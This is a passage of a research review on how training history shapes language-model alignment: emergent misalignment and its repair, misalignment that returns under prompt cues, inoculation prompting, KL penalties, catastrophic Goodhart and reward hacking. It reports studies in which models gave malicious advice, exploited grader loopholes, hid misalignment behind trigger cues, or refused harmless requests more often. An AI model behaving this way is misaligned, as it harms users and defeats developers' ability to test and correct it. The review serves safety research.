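In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) created models that looked alike but had different training histories. They started with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, using different text for each copy: general web pages, web pages chosen by another filter, writing about values and how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism or revision.

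All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which demonstrated refusals. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. Lu and colleagues next gave every copy the same DPO training on 60,000 pairs of responses. This training rewarded helpfulness, and the models lost some of their refusals as a side effect. The table shows the loss in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

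| Test set | Web-text copy | Safety-text copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Overall | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Before DPO, the safety-text copy refused slightly less often than the web-text copy. A developer comparing their scores at that point would have had no reason to expect the safety-text copy to keep more of its refusals.

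Protection depended on the kind of text. The other web filter and the mathematics gave none, and the synthetic educational text gave some, mainly on XSTest. The writing about values had almost no overall effect, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so memorized refusal phrases are unlikely to explain the protection.

The order of training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of about 21 points across the three test sets when the safety text came last, and by about 36 points when it came first. The larger drop was similar to the drop in copies trained only on web text. This shows that later training can remove a mark, but the later training here used 500 million tokens, while 10,000 chat answers of 300 tokens each would contain only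 3 million.

The difference also appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. In a different model, Pythia-1B, refusal fell after DPO by 25.3 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 points in the safety-text copy, although those copies did not start at the same level.

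The effect was smaller when the final 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when that share was about 1%, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, in a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. If the effect depends on the share, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to show the full effect.

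Some of the surviving refusals were undesirable. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests than the other copy and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were. The safety text seems to have left the model more likely to refuse in general, without much improving its judgement.

### A detour through a stronger penalty

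The evidence that training settings leave a mark is thinner. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO by two routes that ended at the same β of 0.01. The direct route used that value for 200 steps. The other began with 200 steps at 0.02 and then took 200 at 0.01. In the standard derivation of DPO, a larger β means a stronger penalty, so this was a detour through a tighter restraint. (Pollanen interprets β the other way round and calls a larger value stronger "alignment pressure".)

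The models had to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. On logic questions, the average margin was +0.29 after the direct route and −0.12 after the detour. A negative margin means that wrong answers got the higher probability. The margin was lower after the detour with all five random seeds. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.032. A rank test, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 0.0625, the lowest possible value with five pairs.

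The detour also had twice as many steps, so the extra training may have caused the damage. A run of 400 steps at a β of 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations. The scores also come from very few questions, three for logic and two for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with false claims), and they vary a lot between runs. In a separate experiment, one model trained with the direct route's settings scored +1.25 on sycophancy, while the five direct-route models here averaged −0.75, a gap twice as large as the one between the two routes. Pollanen concludes that starting with a high β and lowering it is unsafe for DPO, but without the longer control run this is only a possibility.

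### Why old behaviour returns quickly

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason why models lose the effects of alignment training so easily. They treat a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model of limited size compresses its training data best overall by favouring the largest datasets. For an idealized compressor, they prove that adding a little new data worsens the compression of each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

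They call this property elasticity and observed it in models of several types and sizes. Reverse fine-tuning quickly undid alignment until the model was close to its pretraining behaviour, and then the change slowed sharply. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Elasticity should also make a bad phase easy to undo, since the data behind it would be tiny compared with pretraining. But it would pull the flattering model towards the habits of its pretraining text, which may not be frank or kind. The theory is also incomplete, because it treats the model as compressing all its data together, so only the amount of each kind matters. Lu and colleagues kept the amounts fixed and reversed the order, which changed the drop in refusals by about 15 points.

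Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a behaviour leaves a trace after training reverses it. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion weights towards a behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. The last stage started from a checkpoint whose score was close to the original model's, but the longer the first stage had been, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. This was true of safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and broadly malicious behaviour.

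The explanation is that a score adds together many different responses. Let S be the rate at which a model is frank. Let a describe how its frank responses are divided among different wordings, let b do the same for its flattering responses, and let d be the distribution of responses in the training data. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

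S(1 − S) × [a·d − b·d − S(a·a) + (1 − S)(b·b)].

Here a·d means multiplying the two probabilities of each response and adding up the products. The first two terms are the pull of the training data. The third pushes against frankness and the fourth against flattery, and each is stronger when the model expresses that behaviour in fewer ways.

Suppose two models each give a frank response one time in a hundred, and the training data contain ten different frank responses, each equally often. When the first model is frank, it is equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses, including those ten, so a·d is 0.001. The second model has already trained on the ten and gives only those when it is frank, so a·d is 0.1. If both models spread their flattery evenly over 10,000 responses, the second model's frankness initially increases about 90 times as fast, even though both models would score the same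 on a test of frankness before this training.

Huang and colleagues found such a trace. After their models' scores had returned to the starting level, the models still gave the first-stage data a higher probability than the original models did. In one run on safety data, the average log probability per token was −1.04 after the longest first stage, compared with −1.37 originally, a difference of about 33 nats over a 100-token answer. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it did not measure the individual terms of the theory in real models.

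### Emergent misalignment and quick repair

Researchers can create a bad phase on purpose through emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

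To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. These results agree with Anthropic's persona selection theory.

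If narrow training mainly selects a character, a little good training might switch it back. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Both figures are about 2% of the number of insecure examples. The same number of updates on correct health advice brought misalignment down to 0.5%.

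The repair was less complete on other measures. On a broader test, every type of bad behaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses more of the damage, while training in another domain mainly stops it from spreading.

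Some fast recoveries may also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage*. The model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples and then to withstand a second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, and their result does not show that differences in length explain OpenAI's findings, but it does mean that a convincing test of recovery has to rule out length as an explanation.

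### Misalignment that needs a cue

A repaired model might still behave badly when a prompt resembles its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for this after three common treatments for emergent misalignment. They asked eight open-ended questions, both in their usual form and with a feature of the bad training data added. For models trained on insecure code, for example, they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

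The first treatment mixed bad examples with good ones. One test trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. Another mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The second treatment trained models on insecure code first, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations.

The third was to make the bad behaviour look acceptable in the training data. In one dataset, users asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes. A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training to produce the bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour weaker evidence of a bad character. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

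All three treatments produced models that looked aligned, or nearly so, on the ordinary questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
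| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing other data with the insecure code hid the misalignment more than it removed it. With the Python instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, and 22.3% when it made up 20%.

Training on helpful chats afterwards worked far better. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, but both rates are tiny. Eight questions with 100 answers each in three training runs gave 2,400 answers, of which about ten were misaligned with the cue, compared with about one without it. The misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with another benign dataset and with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1,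 so the effect is probably real.

Inoculation prompting left a model with misaligned behavior that could be triggered by cues that would be hard to predict. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without an instruction, the model appeared much less misaligned than one trained without inoculation. But misaligned answers returned under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and the rate reached 31% under some instructions.

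In another test, 90 training examples contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Models trained on them identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included the formatting instruction from those examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Restoring the inoculation instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often made the models identify as Hitler again. A differently worded inoculation instruction left a much narrower trigger, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

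The training data also affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give false answers to trivia questions. When later given the same instruction as in training, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind each answer, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own responses, often with reasoning, so a bad phase during it might leave a weaker mark. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test this.

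The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as described by Dubiński and colleagues. Models became misaligned by learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

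### How far the two repair studies conflict

The studies by Wang and by Dubiński both found that benign training nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues wrote that a few hundred benign examples restore alignment, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass a test of ordinary questions and still behave worse when a cue is present. OpenAI's own broader test, in which some bad behaviours stayed above their original level, supports Dubiński and colleagues' more cautious conclusion.

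The repair data also differed. Dubiński and colleagues used general conversations, so their repair never corrected the model's behaviour on coding tasks, the source of their cue. Wang and colleagues' best repair used secure code. If training in the original domain reverses more of the damage, a model repaired with secure code should behave well even when asked to format its answer as a Python string. Running Dubiński and colleagues' cued questions on such a model would be an easy way to test this.

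The flatterer's developers face the same choice. Suppose the model became contemptuous while assessing pitches laid out as slides, and the developers then trained it to be kind using ordinary chat questions. It might be kind to nearly everyone but still insult a founder who pastes in slides. Adding slides to the later training would be an obvious precaution if the developers knew that the layout triggered the contempt.

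### Good behaviour with the old change still in place

Behaviour can recover without the weights returning to their earlier values, so checking the weights alone can miss a recovery. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on data in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal, raised it to 61%. Yet the fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, so the restored refusals came from a different mechanism.

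Recovery depended on the training data. After RLHF on a different dataset, the refusal rate was only 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of RLHF and supervised training, because the data and settings differed. In their RLHF runs, the model learned about refusals only from low scores for harmful answers, while the supervised data included refusals it could copy.

The same flexibility can help bad behaviour return. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by blocking the internal features that carry it. The method worked well for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training, apparently by other routes. An inactive "toxic persona" feature is therefore weak evidence that a mark is gone. Finding the feature active is more informative, since Wang and colleagues found it more active than usual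 in some models that still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

A finished model can also still respond to internal states from earlier in its training. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) found that fine-tuned models often returned to their earlier behaviour, good or bad, when given the earlier model's activations at a single middle layer.

### What this means for a route through a bad phase

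A model can still reach a good policy after a bad phase of training if the standard is average behaviour on ordinary prompts. In several experiments, models recovered from severe misalignment with much less training than it took to cause it. The case for recovery is weaker if the standard also covers rare situations. At the 0.41% rate, a million prompts containing the cue would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers. The model may also relapse faster if bad examples later get into its training data, as Huang and colleagues found.

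None of these studies shows that a mark is permanent, and the experiment with reversed text order suggests that enough later training can remove one. In practice, it is hard to tell when that has happened. The best way is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that never went through the bad phase.

Developers would start two models from the same checkpoint. One would go through the bad training phase, while the other would train on acceptable responses of the same length and format. Both would then receive the same corrective training. Without the second model, the developers could not tell whether a remaining fault came from the bad phase or was already in the starting model.

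They would first test both models on ordinary prompts and on prompts that share features with the bad training data, such as its layout, subject and instructions. Some of these prompts would give the opposite instructions. With only 100 answers, they would miss a misalignment rate of 0.41% about two times in three, and they would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Developers who planned or recorded the bad phase can find the relevant features in the training logs, but someone who receives a finished model would have to guess them.

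Next, they would compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the bad responses in those logs, including responses too rare to appear in a test. Finally, they would train copies of both models a little further. Some copies would get a small amount of the bad data, to see whether the model with the bad history relapsed faster. Others would get the ordinary training the developers plan to do next, because Lu and colleagues' models differed only after such a step.

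If the models matched on ordinary prompts but differed under cues or relapsed at different speeds, the mark would be hidden. If they matched on every test in several repeated runs, the developers would have good evidence that the mark was gone, at least for the cues they tried. If only the probabilities of the old responses differed, the mark would still exist but might be harmless. Huang and colleagues' models kept a trace of this kind after safety training as well as after bad training.

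## Does a small step keep behaviour acceptable?

One reason to constrain training is to keep the model from entering a phase of bad behaviour that developers would then have to undo. If people trust the starting model and the new policy stays close to it, the new policy should behave in much the same way. On this argument, it is an advantage that training can't move the model far, because this keeps an acceptable policy from becoming unacceptable.

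Some experiments support the idea that a small step keeps behaviour acceptable. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added KL penalties of different strengths to supervised fine-tuning in two model families, and stronger penalties generally reduced the damage to alignment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit its grader up to 49.8% of the time, but with a KL penalty it never did. This was largely because the penalty kept the model from learning much at all, as its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

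The hope behind such penalties is that an outcome that is very unlikely under the starting policy will remain very unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this hope in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* and argue against relying on it. Some arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt it.

### What a small divergence allows

Suppose the starting model gives a catastrophic response, such as a command that wipes a company's records, once in a billion responses. Training raises this to once in a hundred. The divergence is

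0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999999) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats.

A change of 0.15 nats has made the response ten million times as likely. That is less than a tenth of the 1.61 nats needed to make the flatterer frank half the time, and it would raise the flatterer's frankness from 1% to about 10%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

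Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, guarantees that no behaviour's probability can change by more than the square root of half the divergence. At 0.15 nats that is 27 percentage points, so a model that was civil 95% of the time must still be civil at least 68% of the time. But the bound doesn't protect against a behaviour that began at one in a billion, because it would allow a rise to about 27%. To keep the catastrophic response below one in a million, developers would have to cap the divergence at about 0.000006 nats, which would let the flatterer's frankness rise only from 1% to 1.03%.

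Trust regions can be weaker still, because many weight the divergence by the old policy's probabilities. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that this version mainly measures what a model has forgotten. With this weighting, a single update of 0.02 nats could raise the probability of the catastrophic response from one in a billion to nearly 2%. The same change is 0.31 nats when weighted by the new policy's probabilities.

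The divergence is usually an average over prompts as well. If the catastrophic response became certain on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changed, the divergence would be 20.7 nats on that prompt but only 0.002 on average. The improvement guarantee behind TRPO avoids this averaging because it uses the largest divergence on any prompt, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. But nobody can compute that maximum over every prompt users might send.

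A fixed penalty does better than a cap when rewards have a known range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit of exp(1/β) keeps the probability of the catastrophic response to at most about one in 45,000, even if the grader mistakenly gives it the maximum reward. With β at 0.05, that probability can reach 33%. But reward models' scores often have no upper limit, in which case this protection can disappear.

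### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as the sum of a response's real value and an error. Whether the penalty protects depends on how often the error is extremely large. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a threshold t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

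Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. One way to construct such a policy is to give the responses that score above a threshold t a total probability of 1/t, so that they add at least 1 to the average reward. The table shows the divergence this requires for two kinds of tail.

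| Threshold t | Divergence if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Divergence if it is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 0.999 nats |
| 1 million | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the probability of a score falls slowly as the score rises, so a policy can keep the same average by getting ever higher scores ever more rarely, and the step this requires shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, the probability falls so fast that doing this doesn't make the step any smaller.

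The resulting policy is almost the same as the starting model, apart from a rare response with an enormous mistaken score. If real value is light-tailed, the policy's average real value ends up no higher than the starting model's, a failure called catastrophic Goodhart. With heavy tails, the number Z in the exact formula for the best penalized policy is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy.

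The conclusion reverses when value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises real value without limit. For example, if value and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best penalized policy raises the average of each by 1/β. Half of the apparent gain is therefore real, and halving β doubles that real gain.

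Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give a case where the result fails only because the errors aren't independent of quality. Suppose graders score very good and very bad assessments exactly but make large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre assessments, so strong optimization makes the model produce mediocre assessments.

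"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether the scores of two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, have heavy or light tails. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed some with higher scores.

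Other work has found that optimizing a reward model eventually lowers real quality, even though reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors in those experiments depended on real quality. They also point out that their theorem shows only that the bad low-divergence policies exist. Training with a penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find such a policy.

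Any bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, including the 0 or 1 from a program that checks answers. But bounding is risky when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent trading shares with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

A later reply measures distance with the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while the Rényi divergence averages the ratios and then takes the logarithm, which gives large ratios much more influence. Raising the catastrophic response's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred then comes to 11.5 nats instead of 0.15, while making the flatterer always frank still comes to 4.6. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that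 a limit on Rényi divergence bounds the rise in average reward even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that higher-order Rényi penalties kept the trained reward closer to the judgement of a stronger reward model than a KL penalty did. But they agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed, and they had to create heavy tails by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. A Rényi penalty of 11.5 nats also applies to a one-in-a-billion response that happens to be excellent.

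Choosing the best of n samples has a similar safeguard built in, because no response can become more than n times as likely as it was. For example, if a response has a one in a billion chance of appearing in a single sample, choosing the best of 26 samples raises its chance to at most 26 in a billion.

### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

All of this assumes that the reference model is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues consider a reference that has only learned to imitate trusted people. Suppose an adviser never threatens a client, but a model trained to imitate 1,000 of the adviser's conversations still gives threats a probability of one in 1,000. The adviser is only 0.001 nats from the model by the measure that imitation usually minimizes. A policy that makes threats 1% of the time is 0.014 nats from the model but infinitely far from the adviser.

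More data would reduce this error, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations that no data have covered. An ideal imitator cannot exclude the rule "behave as usual until some new event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward", because everything seen so far fits it. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, an imitator that favours simple explanations gives this rule about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An agent in training can then follow the clause while adding about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator over its entire lifetime. More examples help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

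Real language models are not ideal imitators, but Cohen and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that an agent trained with a KL constraint to it exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As an alternative, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

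### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to see when behaviour becomes unacceptable during a run of small steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They saved the open models at intervals over about 40 updates and compared each saved version with a model trained on secure code. The test had 240 unfinished sentences, which each model completed three times.

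Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did so with one seed. The table shows, for each affected model, the last version that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart.

| Model | Last safe update (of 40) | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
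| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. A few updates can therefore be safe even when more of them would not be. But the safe stopping point ranged from update 8 to update 36, and varied by a factor of two between seeds of one model, so developers would have to test each run to find it.

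"Safe" here means the test detected no significant difference. A fault that appears in one response in 1,000 would be missing from all 720 completions nearly half the time. Schreiber and Goldstein also took the latest version that passed, so the safe period would look longer if any of several later versions passed by chance.

Training on reckless medical advice went much worse. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the eventual improvement in loss, and early stopping never preserved 90% of that improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the subject, since advice that endangers patients is already close to the harm the test measures. The flatterer might present the same difficulty. If it learns contempt and criticism of a business plan together, no early version will have learned the criticism without the contempt.

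Stopping early can also hide the misalignment without removing it. With system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the model trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was much closer to that of its secure-code counterpart.

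OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment shrank by 76.5%. The smaller steps also reduced the total change to the model, so this result does not show that many small steps are safer than a few large ones that produce the same total change.

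### What defences cost in learning

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) compares ways to prevent the problem during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad examples: insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. One defence was a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Another, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights need not change to produce it. They also tried inoculation prompting and mixing in 5% of ordinary helpful conversations. A refined version of the mixture left out refusals and used conversations to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did.

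They then checked whether each defence prevented harmless learning. One task changed the meanings of the arithmetic signs, another used questions in Faroese, and a third used reinforcement learning to teach school mathematics to a model with 3 billion weights. The first column below shows the average across the four bad datasets, and the arithmetic column shows results for the hardest version of the task with changed signs.

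| Defence | Misaligned answers | Altered arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random conversations | 2.2% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected conversations | 1.0% | 38.5% | 40.3% | not tested |

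The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment but prevented the model from learning any of the altered arithmetic. It did not interfere with learning Faroese, even though the untrained model scored zero on both tasks, so a low starting score alone does not predict when a penalty will block learning. Preventive steering worked best against misalignment in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it left the model well below its starting score of 66.3%. The selected conversations had the best overall balance, but about 13% of that model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty. Most of these scores come from single runs.

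Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that the KL penalty's protection is fragile, with misalignment spreading after a little further training without it.

A penalty can remove an improvement in behaviour. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made a model exploit its grader less often. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When honest and dishonest solutions earn the same reward, a strong penalty preserves the starting model's mixture of the two, which helps only if training would have made the mixture worse.

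### Constraining the direction

If a change of 0.15 nats can lead to either frankness or catastrophe, it makes sense to control an update's direction as well as its size. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) states the problem as choosing, among all small updates, the one that most improves the target task while keeping change elsewhere within a fixed limit. AsFT, a method described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), keeps each gradient step aligned with directions in the weights that researchers associate with safety.

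*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the permitted directions from a short period of supervised training on clean data. It breaks the resulting weight change into directions ranked by size and keeps the largest few. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of every gradient that lies outside these directions.

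The test used a model with 3 billion weights and mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. Under ordinary training, the model started using the loophole within about 50 steps. Its real success rate, measured without the loophole, peaked at about 0.51 but fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The small KL penalty used in every run did not prevent this. With ten trusted directions, the real success rate was 0.53 after one pass and 0.51 after two.

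Allowing fewer directions gave more protection but left less room to learn. With only one, the model did not start using the loophole heavily within 400 steps, but with five or ten it did after about 200. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole. The method also needs clean examples that already point training the right way, and it lets the reward push training any distance along the trusted directions, forwards or backwards. The flatterer's developers could derive directions from a few frank, kind assessments, but they could not be sure that this would rule out contempt.

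### Testing the next step

Developers can apply an update to a copy of the model and test the copy before keeping it. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, they need about 3 million responses without a failure. Testing each of 1,000 updates this way would take about 3 billion responses. They can also compute the probability of a particular bad response and reject any update that raises it more than, say, tenfold, but this works only for responses that someone has thought to list.

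Tests should compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous version. If they compared only consecutive versions and missed a rise of 0.1 percentage points in contempt at each update, contempt could grow undetected from 1% to 11% over 100 updates.

An agent can also screen its own updates. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the agent uses its current estimate of future reward to block updates that would make its behaviour worse. This reduced reward hacking in simple grid worlds and simulated robots when the agent was given some initial examples free of hacking. The screen depends on the agent's existing judgement, so an agent that had learned to flatter might reject the first updates that would make it more frank.

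Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that two models can give identical outputs and still respond very differently to the next update, even a harmless one. Their proof shows that such fragile models can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. Developers can find out how a model responds to a particular update by applying it to a copy and testing the copy, but the next update starts from new weights, so they have to test again.

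## Ways to reach a policy without passing through the ones in between

Testing every update helps only if there is a path of small updates along which every policy is acceptable. If developers can't find one, they can train on responses from outside the model, jump to a new set of weights, start from a different model, or let an untested policy act with a safe one ready to take over.

### Outside examples in training

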